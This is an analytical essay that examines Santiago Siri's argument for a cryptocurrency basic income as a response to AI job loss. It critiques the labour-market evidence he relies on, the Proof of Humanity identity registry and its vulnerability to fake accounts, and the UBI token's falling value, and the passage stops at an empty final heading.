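# Santiago Siri's case for a crypto-funded universal basic income as an answer to AI job loss

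## Siri's argument from AI job loss to a basic income

Santiago Siri is an Argentine programmer who proposes a basic income in cryptocurrency as an answer to the job losses he expects from artificial intelligence (AI). A basic income is a regular payment to every person, without a means test or a work requirement. Most of its supporters envision a government paying it. Siri would instead issue tokens, which are units of value on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. His case combines a forecast about jobs, a claim about what society owes people and a technical plan for paying them. He has made it piecemeal since 2017 in papers, talks and interviews, and his emphasis on jobs has changed considerably.

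In 2012 Siri co-founded the Partido de la Red, a party for online democracy that stood in the 2013 Buenos Aires city elections. He then founded the Democracy Earth Foundation, a non-profit that writes voting software. Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley start-up investor, helped to fund it. With Kleros, a blockchain arbitration project, Democracy Earth built Proof of Humanity, a registry that links verified people to addresses on the Ethereum blockchain. From 2021 people on the registry could collect a token named UBI, after universal basic income. Siri programmed the token's protocol and directed Proof of Humanity. In the Buenos Aires Times' *Santiago Siri* (2023), an interview first published in Spanish in Perfil, he calls himself "a programmer by trade".

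A scheme that gives every person an equal share is vulnerable to one person, or one program, posing as many people and collecting many shares. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. The defence is proof of personhood, which is any method of showing that an account belongs to a real human who has no other account in the system. Much of Siri's writing is about this defence, and for years he focused on it more than on employment.

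### Siri on AI and work since 2017

Democracy Earth's *The Social Smart Contract* (2017), the earliest text, says little about jobs. It proposes a worldwide system of online voting and promises every verified person a steady supply of a token called "vote". It lists automation among the problems too big for national governments, along with climate change, inequality, terrorism and forced migration. The abstract has a shorter version of this list that omits automation, and it justifies the basic income by the old tension between money and politics, which the authors hoped to bring into balance. The chapter on AI is about weapons and surveillance. It cites a former employee of the military contractor Blackwater, who told the authors that software, rather than a human operator, decided whether to kill in drone strikes "at least 90% of the time".

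The paper connects a basic income with work only far into the text, where it says that a supply of votes will empower people who have to face "the coming challenges of automation". It also bases the size of the payment on working time. It starts from a working year of 2,080 hours and assumes that a basic income is a tenth of a person's earnings, which gives 208 hours a year. Bitcoin's network, which adds a block to its ledger about every ten minutes, would serve as the clock. Each person would receive one vote every 250 blocks, or roughly every 42 hours, which comes to 210 votes a year. The paper proposes to price one vote at one hour of the US federal minimum wage, $7.25. The yearly income would then be about $1,520, against $15,080 for a full-time job at the same wage. That could supplement a wage but not replace one, which fits a paper about political rights.

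Siri's next statement, an essay for the news site CoinDesk called *Humans on the Blockchain* (Siri, 2018), was also about power. It took up warnings by Elon Musk and Sam Altman that AI threatens humanity. Siri asked why, if they were right, anyone should risk giving AI the political power of blockchain networks, where one processor counts as one vote. He wanted a registry of humans, protected by tests that are easy for people and hard for machines. Basic income appears near the end as one possible use of the registry, alongside borderless democracy and peer-to-peer lending. The essay does not discuss unemployment. Siri returned to the same theme a year later in *Machine Learning Resistance for Human Rights on the Blockchain*, a talk at the Ethereum developers' conference Devcon 5. He argued that the industry had learned from Bitcoin's design to build governance around machines, and that anonymity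 had left it open to Sybil attacks.

In October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT, Siri told an interviewer that he felt "seriously threatened" as a programmer, because AI now "programmes better than most programmers", besides writing music and articles and interpreting contracts. He expected AI to affect virtually every sector. He called for projects in which AI helps to subsidise or finance a basic income, because "many people will lose their jobs, or they will have to be transferred". He did not say in the interview that the payment must be in crypto, and a tax on AI companies, paid out in pesos, would satisfy everything he asked for there.

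The token came back in March 2025. Democracy Earth's *A Minimalist Framework for Equitable UBI* (2025) opens with identity, much as the 2018 essay did, stating that every digital system that distributes something must tell unique humans from duplicates. Siri turns to employment in a late passage on AI services that would accept the token as payment. He writes that as AI raises productivity and "potentially displaces certain forms of labor", a basic income becomes "more socially necessary".

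Siri made the argument from jobs most fully in one version of *A Minimalist Framework for Equitable UBI*, an undated paper written under the name santisiri. He keeps it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in a project called ubi.agent. This version begins with inequality and jobs lost to technology. He puts the share of American jobs "at high risk of automation" over the next few decades at as much as 47%, which in his view makes a basic income "not just a social policy choice but a potential economic necessity". The rest of the paper is a design for paying that income.

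On 24 September 2026, El Cronista's *Entre el “Armagedón” tecnológico y el optimismo argentino* (2026) presented Siri as a guest in a streamed debate on AI's disruptive effects and on leadership in a world where "the future has ceased to exist". But ten days later, in Diario Jornada's *Santiago Siri* (2026), he was cheerful. Speaking at an industrial fair in the Patagonian city of Comodoro Rivadavia, he compared the fear of AI to earlier fears of the printing press and the computer, and called it a natural reaction to change. He said that human needs have always been infinite, and that as long as they exist "there will surely be new forms of work" to meet them.

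### The steps of the argument

Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI will cost many people their jobs.
2. New work will not restore their incomes, or not soon enough.
3. When wages fail that many people, everyone should receive an income whether or not they work.
4. AI itself can supply the money.
5. Tokens can carry the payment to anyone who proves to be a unique human.

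The conclusion is a basic income funded by AI and paid in tokens to the people on a registry of humans. Siri has rarely asserted all of this at once.

| Text | AI costs jobs | A basic income should follow | AI pays for it | Payment in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy Earth, 2017 | Passing mentions of automation | Yes, mainly for political reasons | No | Yes, in votes |
| Siri, 2018 | No | One possible use of a registry | No | Not specified |
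| Buenos Aires Times, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least in part | Not mentioned |
| Democracy Earth, March 2025 | Potentially | "More socially necessary" | Through AI services | Yes |
| santisiri, undated | Yes, with the 47% figure | "Potential economic necessity" | Through a share of AI revenue | Yes |

The table has no column for the claim that new work will fail to make up for the lost jobs, because Siri doesn't argue for it in any of these texts. Yet his argument depends on it. Economies destroy and create jobs all the time, and a high rate of destruction alone does not leave people without an income. In the ubi.agent paper, Siri cites the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* on the transformation of labour markets. That report forecast that machines might displace 85 million jobs by 2025 while 97 million new roles emerged. The forecast was based on a survey of employers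 and deserves no great trust, but a projection of net job growth is an odd source for a paper about jobs running out.

In his remark in Comodoro Rivadavia, Siri gives up the suggestion that job loss from AI is permanent, but not the claim that many people will lose their jobs. Someone can lose a job to AI and find a new kind of job three years later, and Siri had allowed for that in 2023 when he spoke of people who would have to transfer. The concession matters because permanent job loss would make a basic income a necessity rather than one good policy among several. If displaced workers do find new work, unemployment insurance and retraining might support them until then. The challenge Siri stressed to Diario Jornada was that people will have to keep learning all their lives.

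Siri also assumes that people will meet new needs better or more cheaply than machines, or that customers will insist on a person. Otherwise, new needs won't create jobs for people. In El Cronista's *El riesgo de quedar en offside laboral frente a la IA*, the Argentine economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati argues that customers will insist on a person. He borrows the philosopher Walter Benjamin's word "aura" for the quality that makes him willing to pay more for something original or handmade. Siri similarly says that a camera recording children playing football is different from their father watching them. Both men are surely right that such value exists, but the father is not paid to watch, and it is unclear whether such value can support tens of millions of livelihoods.

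### What the 47% measured

Siri credits the 47% to *The Second Machine Age*, a 2014 book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT, but it comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. They used a US government database that describes the skills and activities involved in each of 702 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these occupations by hand as automatable or not, based on whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the tasks, given enough data. An algorithm learned from those labels how automatability varies with nine traits, including manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others, and then assigned every occupation a probability of automation. Frey and Osborne classed occupations above 70% as high risk, and these employed 47% of American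 workers.

The figure is therefore the share of workers in occupations that experts, and an algorithm trained on their judgements, classified as technically possible to automate. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs automation would eliminate. They left out the price of machines, wages, regulation, public resistance and the creation of new jobs. Their time frame was loose, perhaps a decade or two. Siri's phrase "at high risk of automation" is accurate, but he uses the figure to argue that a basic income is an economic necessity, which a measure of what machines could do cannot show.

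Other economists objected to measuring risk by occupation. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn pointed out in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) that people with the same job title do different tasks. A clerk in an occupation considered likely to be automated may spend much of the week with customers or in meetings. Arntz and her colleagues estimated each worker's risk from a survey in which workers reported their own tasks. They found that 9% of jobs were highly automatable on average across 21 countries, and also 9% in the United States. Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini extended the approach to 32 countries in *Automation, Skills Use and Training* (2018) and found that 14% of jobs were highly automatable and another 32% were likely to change substantially.

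The estimate fell by a factor of three to five once researchers looked at tasks. But the lower figures don't refute Siri either, because they rely on Frey and Osborne's expert labels, which predate language models. Frey and Osborne gave developers of application software about a 4% probability of automation because they believed creative and social skills would protect people for longest. Ten years later Siri, a programmer, told an interviewer that AI had already overtaken most of his profession. All of these figures are old guesses about machines that turned out differently, so an argument about AI in the 2020s should not depend on any of them.

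### Employment since ChatGPT

Payroll records are better evidence, and through 2025 they partly supported Siri's premise. Erik Brynjolfsson, whose book Siri cites, worked with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen on *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), which used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll firm, to compare occupations by their exposure to AI. After controlling for firm-wide shocks, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where AI mostly automates tasks, and did not appear where it mostly assists the worker. This is the closest evidence to the job loss Siri described, though the losses fell on one age group and the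 comparison cannot fully exclude other causes, such as the end of the technology industry's hiring boom.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much smaller effects in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They asked 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, at 7,000 workplaces, about their chatbot use and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Many workers used chatbots, but the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero in every occupation, and the estimates ruled out average changes larger than about 1%. Denmark may have been slower than the United States to cut junior posts. The study's design also works best for people who already have jobs, whereas the American losses fell on people trying to get their first one.

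In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab found no discernible disruption to the American labor market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations changed only slightly faster than in earlier periods of technological change, and part of the shift began before ChatGPT appeared.

These results fit together fairly well. A fall in hiring among the youngest workers in a few occupations can be severe for them and barely visible in national totals. Up to mid-2025, the evidence supported a claim about entry-level work in exposed occupations, but not one about mass unemployment. The reassuring results are weak evidence about later years, because the Danish workers were using the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which were far weaker than those on sale in late 2026, and firms usually take years to reorganise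 around a new technology.

Argentine press coverage in 2026 pointed in similar directions, though none of it is research. Diario Panorama's *Paradoja de la IA* (2026), an opinion piece, cited Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures showing that recent American graduates in computing had a higher unemployment rate than those in philosophy. The author took this as a sign that employers want judgement, but a difference between two degree subjects doesn't show whether AI or an ordinary slump in technology hiring is responsible. Diario Panorama's *El impacto laboral de la IA* (2026) also singled out an unforeseen effect on the young, and added that Argentina's large informal sector might moderate the impact. American figures for salaried office work should therefore be applied with caution to Siri's home country, where such work is only part of the labour market.

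New work of the kind Siri predicted also exists. La Nación's *Nueva paradoja de la IA* (2026) described growing demand for professionals who correct AI's mistakes in graphic design, video editing, proofreading and writing. But these people repair a machine's output in trades where they used to produce the whole thing, and an employer who needs an editor for an hour may previously have needed a writer for a day. Without figures for pay and hours, the demand for correctors is weak evidence about whether incomes recover.

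### From lost jobs to an income for everyone

Santiago Bilinkis, another Argentine technologist, shares Siri's expectation that machines will replace a great many jobs, and told an audience that Argentina leads the world in the share at risk. But he proposes a different remedy in La Nación's *En vez de repartir el dinero se podrá distribuir el trabajo*. He argues that if society can produce the same wealth with half the employment, it could divide up the remaining work instead of handing out money. Shorter hours for all would let people keep a job and a wage. However, work is hard to divide when the jobs left need scarce skills. Siri could fairly reply that a payment reaches people whose skills nobody wants, though he does not do so in any of the texts above.

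Brynjolfsson and McAfee don't support Siri on this point either. In the book he cites for the 47%, they considered a basic income but preferred a negative income tax, which tops up low earnings and so keeps a reward for working. They argued that work gives people structure and self-respect as well as money. In their view, a basic income deals with need but does nothing about idleness.

One version of the case depends less on how many jobs disappear. In Continuations' *BIG and BOT Policy Proposals (Transcript)*, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger describes a basic income as a floor under everybody's income that leaves the labour market in place. People get paid first, then choose what to work on, and can still take a job to earn more. He thinks a society with such a floor could embrace automation instead of fearing it. This would suit Siri's view as of October 2026, since he expects new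 forms of work and would presumably like people to move into them without panic. However, it works only if the basic income is enough to live on, which Wenger measures by food, clothing and shelter. The 210 votes a year in the 2017 design, worth about $1,520 at the foundation's proposed price, would not have covered those in the United States.

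## Proof of personhood as the basis of the right to an income

A state deciding whom to pay a basic income normally starts with its citizens or legal residents. Siri wants the income to reach everyone, including people whom no state has registered, so he makes proof of being a unique human the only condition. CriptoNoticias (2021) reported that the people collecting the UBI token included Marcos Galperin, then chief executive of the online marketplace MercadoLibre, who got the same hourly payment as everybody else.

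The claim took its boldest form in 2017, when start-ups were raising money through initial coin offerings, or sales of new tokens to the public. Democracy Earth announced an "Initial Rights Offering", which would give every human being its vote token "as a right". People could also buy votes with Bitcoin or Ether, and sell the ones they received.

Anyone who joined late would start with as many votes as the earliest member had received by then. If Bob joined 1,500 Bitcoin blocks after Alice, and Charlie 1,000 blocks after Bob, Bob would start with six votes and Charlie with ten. A person would lose nothing by joining late, which is how a right ought to work. Democracy Earth admitted that the rule made members equal only at the start, since they could pass their votes on at any time. The UBI token of 2021, by contrast, paid nothing for the time before a person registered.

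Democracy Earth argued that people are free only if they can say no to others, and that lack of money is the most immediate obstacle to this for most of humanity. This is a serious moral argument for a basic income in any country.

Siri later applied the claim to people without papers. His 2018 essay cited a World Bank figure of 1.1 billion people who lack an official identity. Organisations of excluded workers in Latin America had told him that 10 to 15% of their members had none, because their parents had abandoned them or never registered them. In spring 2021, in The Defiant's *Identity is The One Vulnerability Being Exploited Across All Systems*, he said that a child in Bangalore would get the same income as a child in Connecticut, and that the "only requirement is that you're able to prove that you're human". That September, he told a conference that he hoped to bring Proof of Humanity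 to a refugee camp, and asked what rights and means of subsistence refugees reaching Europe would have.

### Who would owe the money

A registry of unique humans can identify who would hold a right to an income, but even a perfect list of every person on Earth would not show that anybody has a duty to pay one.

Earlier defenders of unconditional payments specified who owed the money. Thomas Paine argued in 1797 that landowners owed everyone compensation for land that had once belonged to all. In a national scheme, the state owes the payments and can raise taxes to fund them. Siri's scheme doesn't require citizenship, so it can include refugees, but it has no taxpayers to fund it. The 2017 paper cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights when discussing the value of a vote, but the articles it quotes concern opinion, assembly and taking part in government. Article 25, on an adequate standard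 of living, would support Siri's case better, though the declaration relies on states to fulfil it.

Siri's designs avoid the question of who must pay for the income by creating tokens. Software can issue a token without taking anything from anyone, so a right to tokens is easy to honour. But recipients can use tokens to pay the rent only if somebody will give something for them, and each new token dilutes those already in circulation. The people who choose to buy or hold the token bear the cost.

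Siri has also described the income as an incentive rather than a right. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev et al. 2020), a review of seven identity systems that he co-wrote with three others, treats a basic income as an "objective incentive" that gets people to join and ideally makes honest membership worth more to them than they could get by selling their identities. This is sensible design, but an operator could cut an incentive once it has served its purpose, and could not do the same to an income owed to everyone simply for being a person.

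### From video proofs to Proof of Humanity

In his 2018 essay, Siri treated bots and duplicate registrations as separate problems. He proposed countering bots with "Turing-impossible" proofs, which would be too hard for machines. His example was a video he had made as a birth certificate for his daughter Roma. The video could stay private, because only a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, would go on the blockchain. The fingerprint shows that the file existed at a certain time and that nobody has altered it since.

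To keep out duplicates, existing members would vouch for newcomers. A trust graph, a map of who trusts whom, would give more say to members whom others trusted. Validators would also stake money, and anyone who exposed a false identity could claim that money. Siri saw that reputation scores concentrate power in a few members, whom others could then bribe, so he added a lottery to choose the validators. Those who had staked more would be less likely to get another turn. He expected people to use their turns on their families first.

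This design is weak against duplicates. If the videos stay private, nobody can compare a new face with the old ones, and a person with two separate circles of friends could collect two sets of attestations. Siddarth and colleagues acknowledged both problems two years later, writing that tests of humanity do not stop one person from passing several times and that nobody had shown that webs of trust could withstand several kinds of attack at once.

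Proof of Humanity, which opened in March 2021, made the videos public. Siri explained the process to The Defiant, and a basic income campaigner wrote a guide to it late that year (Santens, in *Proof of Humanity and the Universal Basic Income Coin*). It went as follows:

1. The applicant submits a name, which may be a pseudonym, with a short biography, a photograph and a video. In the video the applicant displays an Ethereum address and certifies, in English, that they are a real human who is not yet on the registry.
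2. The applicant pays a refundable deposit, which was 0.18 ether in spring 2021 and 0.128 ether late that year.
3. A registered member vouches for the applicant. The software processes each member's vouches one at a time, at three and a half days each, so thirty vouches take 105 days. This keeps one fake account from quickly bringing in a crowd of others.
4. During those three and a half days anyone can challenge the application. Challenges go to Kleros, where jurors who have staked tokens decide. An applicant who loses forfeits the deposit to the challenger and the jurors. Appeals cost more with each round.
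5. If nobody challenges, the deposit comes back and the tokens start to flow. Registration at first lasted six months and later a year, and renewal repeats every step except the vouching.

Siri himself lost his place for a week under these rules, after someone challenged his video because it did not show the last six or seven characters of his Ethereum address. He had to record a new video, ask the community for a vouch and wait again. Federico Ast, the chief executive of Kleros, called this equality before the law and asked his audience to imagine Facebook removing Mark Zuckerberg's profile. Ast was right that the rules bound a founder, but the complaint was about a badly framed picture, not whether Siri was human or had registered twice. If the income is due to every person, that is a poor reason to lose it. The deposit encourages such challenges, since a challenger earns as much from a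 flaw in a genuine application as from a fraud. Someone also challenged Santens's renewal while he was still writing his guide.

Ast said in September 2021 that the team had not detected any duplicates. That is encouraging, although duplicates are hard to find. In 2017, Democracy Earth had proposed showing members random pairs of videos and asking whether both showed the same person. Cossar, Merk and colleagues (2024) report in *Proof of Humanity* that the registry had over 17,000 people within two years, which makes about 144 million possible pairs. Face-matching software could narrow the search.

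Even a registry without duplicates can pay the wrong people. On Idena, a similar network, members all over the world solved picture puzzles at the same moment, so that nobody could easily take part twice. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found in *Compressed to 0* that hidden pools of accounts still soon emerged. "Puppeteers" controlled most of them and, at best, paid people to keep proving that they were unique. In return, the puppeteers got access to the participants' secret keys, according to a longer summary of the work, *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (2024). Paula Berman, who co-wrote the study, had written the 2020 review with Siri. The same trick could work on Proof of Humanity, because a buyer would only need a real person to hold up the buyer's address. The people most likely to sell are those who need cash now, whom the income is meant to help.

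### Privacy, cost and the people left out

Within days of the launch, users complained about putting photographs and videos on a public ledger. CriptoNoticias reported that some called the project a "honeypot" for identifying and labelling people who hold cryptocurrency. Anyone can look up an Ethereum address and see its balance and payments, and the registry links that address to a face. Siri and his co-authors had warned in 2020 that the video was "effectively a biometrics" and would probably put many people off. In 2021 Siri replied that applicants need not give a legal name and that the site warned them about the link to their address. But using a pseudonym does little to protect people whose faces are clearly visible in their videos.

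Siri has been harsher about World, formerly Worldcoin, which Sam Altman co-founded. Its spherical scanner, the Orb, turns a person's iris into a numerical code. People receive tokens for being scanned, and Time's *The Orb Will See You Now* valued this reward at about $42. In Argentina, where more than 500,000 people had accepted a scan by around mid-2024, it was worth about $120. Siri called this "pure clientelism", money in exchange for one's identity, according to CriptoNoticias. He compared it to Peronism, the political movement whose opponents accuse it of trading benefits for votes, and added that biometric records are especially sensitive in a country that has lived through dictatorships. The charge is awkward for him because his own registry, Proof of Humanity, rewarded people with tokens for publishing their faces. He would have a stronger case about control, since a company runs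 World, whereas Proof of Humanity's members could vote on its rules.

The cost of registering also excluded people. Late in 2021 an applicant needed at least 0.14 ether, or about $588, most of it for the deposit. At the UBI token's price then, that was nearly seven months of the income an applicant would receive. Siri conceded in 2021 that many people in developing countries could not afford the deposit and that Ethereum's transaction fees alone shut out a lot of them. He answered that members could crowdfund deposits for others, which he described with some pride in Globant's *Santiago Siri and the social impact of blockchain* (2022). In his October 2022 talk, *Universal Basic Income for Humanity*, Siri presented a second version of the registry that would cut costs by running on a cheaper network on top of Ethereum.

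Both measures would help, but a refugee would still need a camera, an internet connection, a crypto wallet and a sponsor on the registry. Democracy Earth admitted in 2017 that a central authority was the only alternative it knew of for people without access to video. By October 2022 the registry had reached almost 20,000 people.

### The split over the registry

Siri wrote in 2018 that whoever controls the register of voters can manipulate an election. Similarly, whoever controls a register of people entitled to an income can manipulate who receives it. Proof of Humanity tried to prevent this by giving each registered person one vote on how to run the register, but its two founding organisations fell out in 2022.

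MEDLab's *Proof of Humanity DAO* (2026), a case study, traces the conflict to different visions of the project at Democracy Earth and Kleros. Members also fought over who should administer the Telegram groups where they debated, and rival groups multiplied. Sofia Cossar and colleagues concluded that weak democratic procedures had deepened the division. Their group, BlockchainGov, disclosed that Cossar had worked with Democracy Earth and that her colleague Jamilya Kamalova belonged to the Kleros research team. One member who welcomed their findings complained that disputes between the registry and Kleros, which also supplied the court, had no neutral arbitrator.

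In September 2022, *A Peaceful Fork* (clesaege.eth, santi.eth and Andrei, 2022) proposed splitting the project into a Kleros version and a UBI version and dividing the funds equally. A reply that appears to be Siri's called the proposal "fraudulent", saying it reused his text and added a vote on constitutions that he had not accepted. One of his co-authors answered that Siri had agreed to the vote in conversation and had then blocked him.

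Members adopted the plan that November. It would have frozen the original list by setting the arbitration fee too high for anyone to pay, and newcomers would have had to wait for the lists that replaced it. By July 2023 nobody had carried out the plan, and a first-round vote backed a proposal to drop it (drlorente97.eth (2023), in *Abandon protocol split and move forward*). The UBI side published code for its own registry, Open Proof of Humanity, with "independent courts". In April 2026 only the Kleros-supported version seemed active.

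### A phone number in place of a face

The March 2025 framework would verify applicants without using their faces. Applicants would first pass "conversational challenges" about implied context, subtle humour or ambiguous situations. They would then prove that they control a phone number nobody has registered before, using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, in this case the number. Siri published a simplified version of the code that is short enough to check by hand.

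The applicant feeds a small program, called a circuit, two private inputs: a phone number *p* and a random number *s*, known as a salt. The circuit combines them into a hash, *h* = *H*(*p*, *s*). It also takes a public flag *e*, which should be 0 for a new number and 1 for a registered one. The only condition it places on the flag is

*e* × (1 − *e*) = 0.

This equation holds only if *e* is 0 or 1. The circuit never compares *h* with the hashes already on the registry, so an applicant can set the flag to 0 even if the number has been registered before. A separate contract is supposed to receive the hash and reject repeats, but the circuit outputs only the flag. Taken literally, the code would register one person under 0, another under 1 and nobody after that.

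Making the hash public would fix this error but not the flaws in the design. Applicants choose their own salt, so the same phone number with a new salt gives a new hash, which the contract would accept as a new person. Without the salt, the same number would always give the same hash, but anyone could then hash every possible phone number and find out which ones are on the list. A trusted service could keep one secret salt for everybody and, unlike the sketch, check that applicants control their phones by texting them a code. That would probably work, but it would bring back the central authority that Siri has been trying to avoid since 2017.

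Siri anticipates a simpler objection, that people can own several phones and buy virtual numbers "for pennies". He replies that the system need not stop every attack as long as attacks are unprofitable. This standard is reasonable, and it can be applied to Proof of Humanity. At late-2021 prices, a fake profile would have earned about $1,050 in a year and required a deposit of about $540. Ignoring fees and effort, cheating would have been profitable unless challengers caught about two in three fakes.

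The 2025 design is worse at deterring fake accounts because its identity check requires no deposit. A fake account would collect about 24 tokens a day. If a token were worth one cent, a phone number bought for ten cents would pay for itself in about ten hours. The incentive to create fake accounts also grows as the scheme succeeds. In 2021 Siri hoped for an income of $200 to $300 a month, which would earn each fake account at least $2,400 a year. Faking an identity would have to cost more than that, while proving a real one would have to remain affordable for a refugee.

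Siri relies on the token's economic rules to make up for weak identity checks, but the rules mostly penalise large balances. They include a charge on holdings and a cap of 50,000 tokens per account, and accounts with below-average balances receive up to 50% more income. Someone with a hundred small accounts would avoid most of the penalties and collect the bonus a hundred times. Siri considers this evasion when he discusses the cap, and answers that the identity checks make extra accounts too expensive. The argument is circular, since he had defended the weak checks by pointing to the economic rules.

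### Tests that machines were supposed to fail

The 2018 and 2025 designs both rely on tasks that are hard for machines. Siri knew that these tasks would not stay hard, and wrote in 2018 that the format of the proof should stay open to debate. In 2020 he and his co-authors reported that people solved Idena's picture puzzles 95% of the time, compared with 60 to 76% for AI systems. In March 2025 he still counted on people understanding natural language better than machines.

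That was doubtful even then. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 follow implied context, resolve ambiguous wording and explain jokes about as well as most people, in seconds and at very little cost. Their remaining weaknesses are mostly in visual perception and in consistency over many attempts, which a short written conversation is unlikely to expose. Harder questions would mainly exclude people. Video is not much safer, because generators can now produce convincing footage of a person reading a statement.

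Siri's forecast about jobs makes this problem worse. A machine that can replace programmers and writers can also pass a chat test that every adult must be able to pass. So the more accurate his forecast is, the less he can rely on such tests to decide who gets the income.

Siddarth and colleagues describe "pseudonym parties", where people meet at a set place and time and issue each other credentials. These checks work however good AI becomes, because nobody can be in two places at once, and they need not record anyone's name or face. But people have to keep attending, and those in remote places may have no gathering they can get to.

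## The UBI token of 2021 and what it paid

People on the Proof of Humanity registry received their income in the UBI token, which went live on Ethereum on 10 March 2021. The project created 10 million tokens in advance. CriptoNoticias reported that 20% went to early contributors, 40% would reward people who put money into the market for the token, and 40% stayed in a community treasury. Later tokens were to go to people on the registry, who would each receive one an hour, or 720 in a 30-day month and 8,760 in a year.

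### From the drip to the market

People receive the tokens continuously instead of in a monthly transfer. Recording a payment to every person every second would cost far too much, so the token's contract calculates balances from elapsed time. It stores when each person last moved tokens and adds 0.00028 tokens for every second since. When the person sends or burns (permanently destroys) tokens, the contract records the accrued amount in the ledger and starts counting again. A member explained this in *Tokenomics for UBI*, a long thread on the project's forum about how to maintain the token's value.

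The project promised no exchange rate. At the launch, El Cronista reported that supply and demand would set the token's price. Members could vote on the rate of issue, and Siri asked mockingly which currency prints trillions without allowing a vote. That July, *Creation of the UBI DAO* (santisiri, RustyTheGamer and colleagues, 2021) proposed a separate governing body for the token's monetary policy, and members approved it. The rate of issue was still one token an hour in April 2022.

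Recipients who wanted money sold their tokens on Uniswap, an exchange that runs as software on Ethereum. People on Uniswap trade with pools of two tokens, such as UBI and ether, or UBI and Dai, a token that tracks the dollar, instead of choosing from a list of buyers and sellers. Investors fill the pools and earn a fee on each trade. Someone who sells UBI adds it to a pool and takes out the other token, which lowers the price of UBI. In Uniswap's standard pools, the product of the two amounts stays constant, apart from fees.

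The pools were small relative to the number of tokens the project issued. About 50 days after the launch, Siri told The Defiant that the pools held around $700,000 and that the registry listed nearly 5,000 people. If the price was 20 cents and half of the $700,000 was in UBI, the pools held 1.75 million tokens, about as many as 5,000 people would receive in two weeks. If those people had sold all the tokens they received in that time and nobody had bought any, the UBI in the pools would have doubled, the ether and Dai would have halved, and the price would have dropped to five cents.

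The project tried to draw more funds into the pools by rewarding investors with extra UBI tokens. Santens, the basic income campaigner, put the yearly reward rate at 66 to 73% in late 2021 and warned that a fall in the token's price could cost investors more than they earned. The rewards had lapsed by the summer of 2022, and Proof of Humanity's forum lists several proposals to restore them.

Siri had more hope for the vaults, which the project built with the community of Yearn, a service that invests crypto deposits for interest. People deposited Dai or ether, and when they withdrew it, they kept half the interest. The other half was used to buy UBI tokens on Uniswap and burn them. Siri thought that enough deposits could keep the supply under control while the registry grew.

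The ether vault filled to its limit of 400 ether, about $1.7 million at the time. At a return of 10% a year, the rate Siri used as an example, half the interest comes to about $7,000 a month. At 12 cents a token, the price when Santens was writing, that would buy and burn about 58,000 tokens, the amount 81 people received in a month.

### What the payments were worth

The price fell almost from the start. One early post in *Tokenomics for UBI* complained that the token had lost 25 to 50% of its value every day for a week. The price was still 47 cents when Marcos Galperin joined, El Cronista reported, which made a month's tokens worth about $340. After 50 days, Siri said the income had never been less than "$100 or $200 per month". By 19 July, a month's tokens were worth about $34. CriptoNoticias linked the drop to the slump in cryptocurrencies since May, which surely contributed, although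 the token had been falling since its launch, well before then.

In September 2021, Siri told a conference that his ideal was an income of $200 to $300 a month. At that day's price of 3.9 cents per UBI token, recipients were getting $28 a month.

A month later the income briefly exceeded his target. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, had joined the registry in July and often named it among his favourite projects, according to TIME's *How Blockchain Could Solve the Problem of Digital Identity*. In October he spent 50 ether, about $200,000, on UBI tokens and burned them, which cut the supply by almost 10%. Santens wrote that the price rose from four cents to over $2. CoinGecko's price page, *Universal Basic Income*, gives a lower peak of $1.39 on 19 October. Even by the lower figure, the market was so thin that one person's purchase and endorsement could multiply the price more than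 thirtyfold. Within weeks the price had fallen to about 12 cents.

By April 2022 the token was back at four cents, according to *On the Proof of Humanity project* (Jaza, 2022), a blog post by a newcomer to crypto who had registered out of interest in online democracy. He had paid about $80 in nonrefundable fees, equal to nearly three months of income from the token at that price. In mid-2026 CoinGecko and the portfolio tracker Delta still listed the token, at less than a hundredth of a cent.

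| Date | Price of one token | Value of 720 tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, when Galperin joined | $0.47 | $338 | El Cronista |
| 19 July 2021 | $0.047 | $34 | CriptoNoticias |
| September 2021 | $0.039 | $28 | CriptoNoticias |
| 19 October 2021 (peak) | $1.39 | $1,001 | CoinGecko |
| Late 2021 | $0.12 | $86 | Santens |
| April 2022 | $0.04 | $29 | Jaza |
| About June 2026 | $0.000097 | $0.07 | CoinGecko |
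| 16 August 2026 | $0.000081 | $0.06 | Delta |

The token still trades, but very little. CoinGecko showed about $9 of trading over 24 hours, and Delta showed about $36 over the 24 hours before its 16 August reading. A full year of the income was worth 71 cents that August.

It is unclear how many people still receive UBI. In its first weeks, the registry grew by 1,000 people every ten days. At that rate it would have reached about 58,000 by October 2022, but Siri reported almost 20,000 that month. Payments also stop when a registration expires. Registrations lasted two years by 2022, so everyone who had joined by that October would have had to renew by late 2024 to keep receiving the token. Renewing requires another video, and payments of six cents a month give people little reason to make one.

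Nobody seems to have measured how the money affected recipients. Siri's October 2022 talk at Devcon promised "direct testimonials from users" about the token's effect on their lives. Such accounts could show that the payments helped some people, which there is no reason to doubt. Santens pointed out that the $86 a month of late 2021 would be modest help in Europe or the United States but could transform a life in Kenya or Uganda. However, it is hard for a household to budget around an income that goes from $28 to $1,000 and back to $29 within eight months.

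### The sums behind $250 a month

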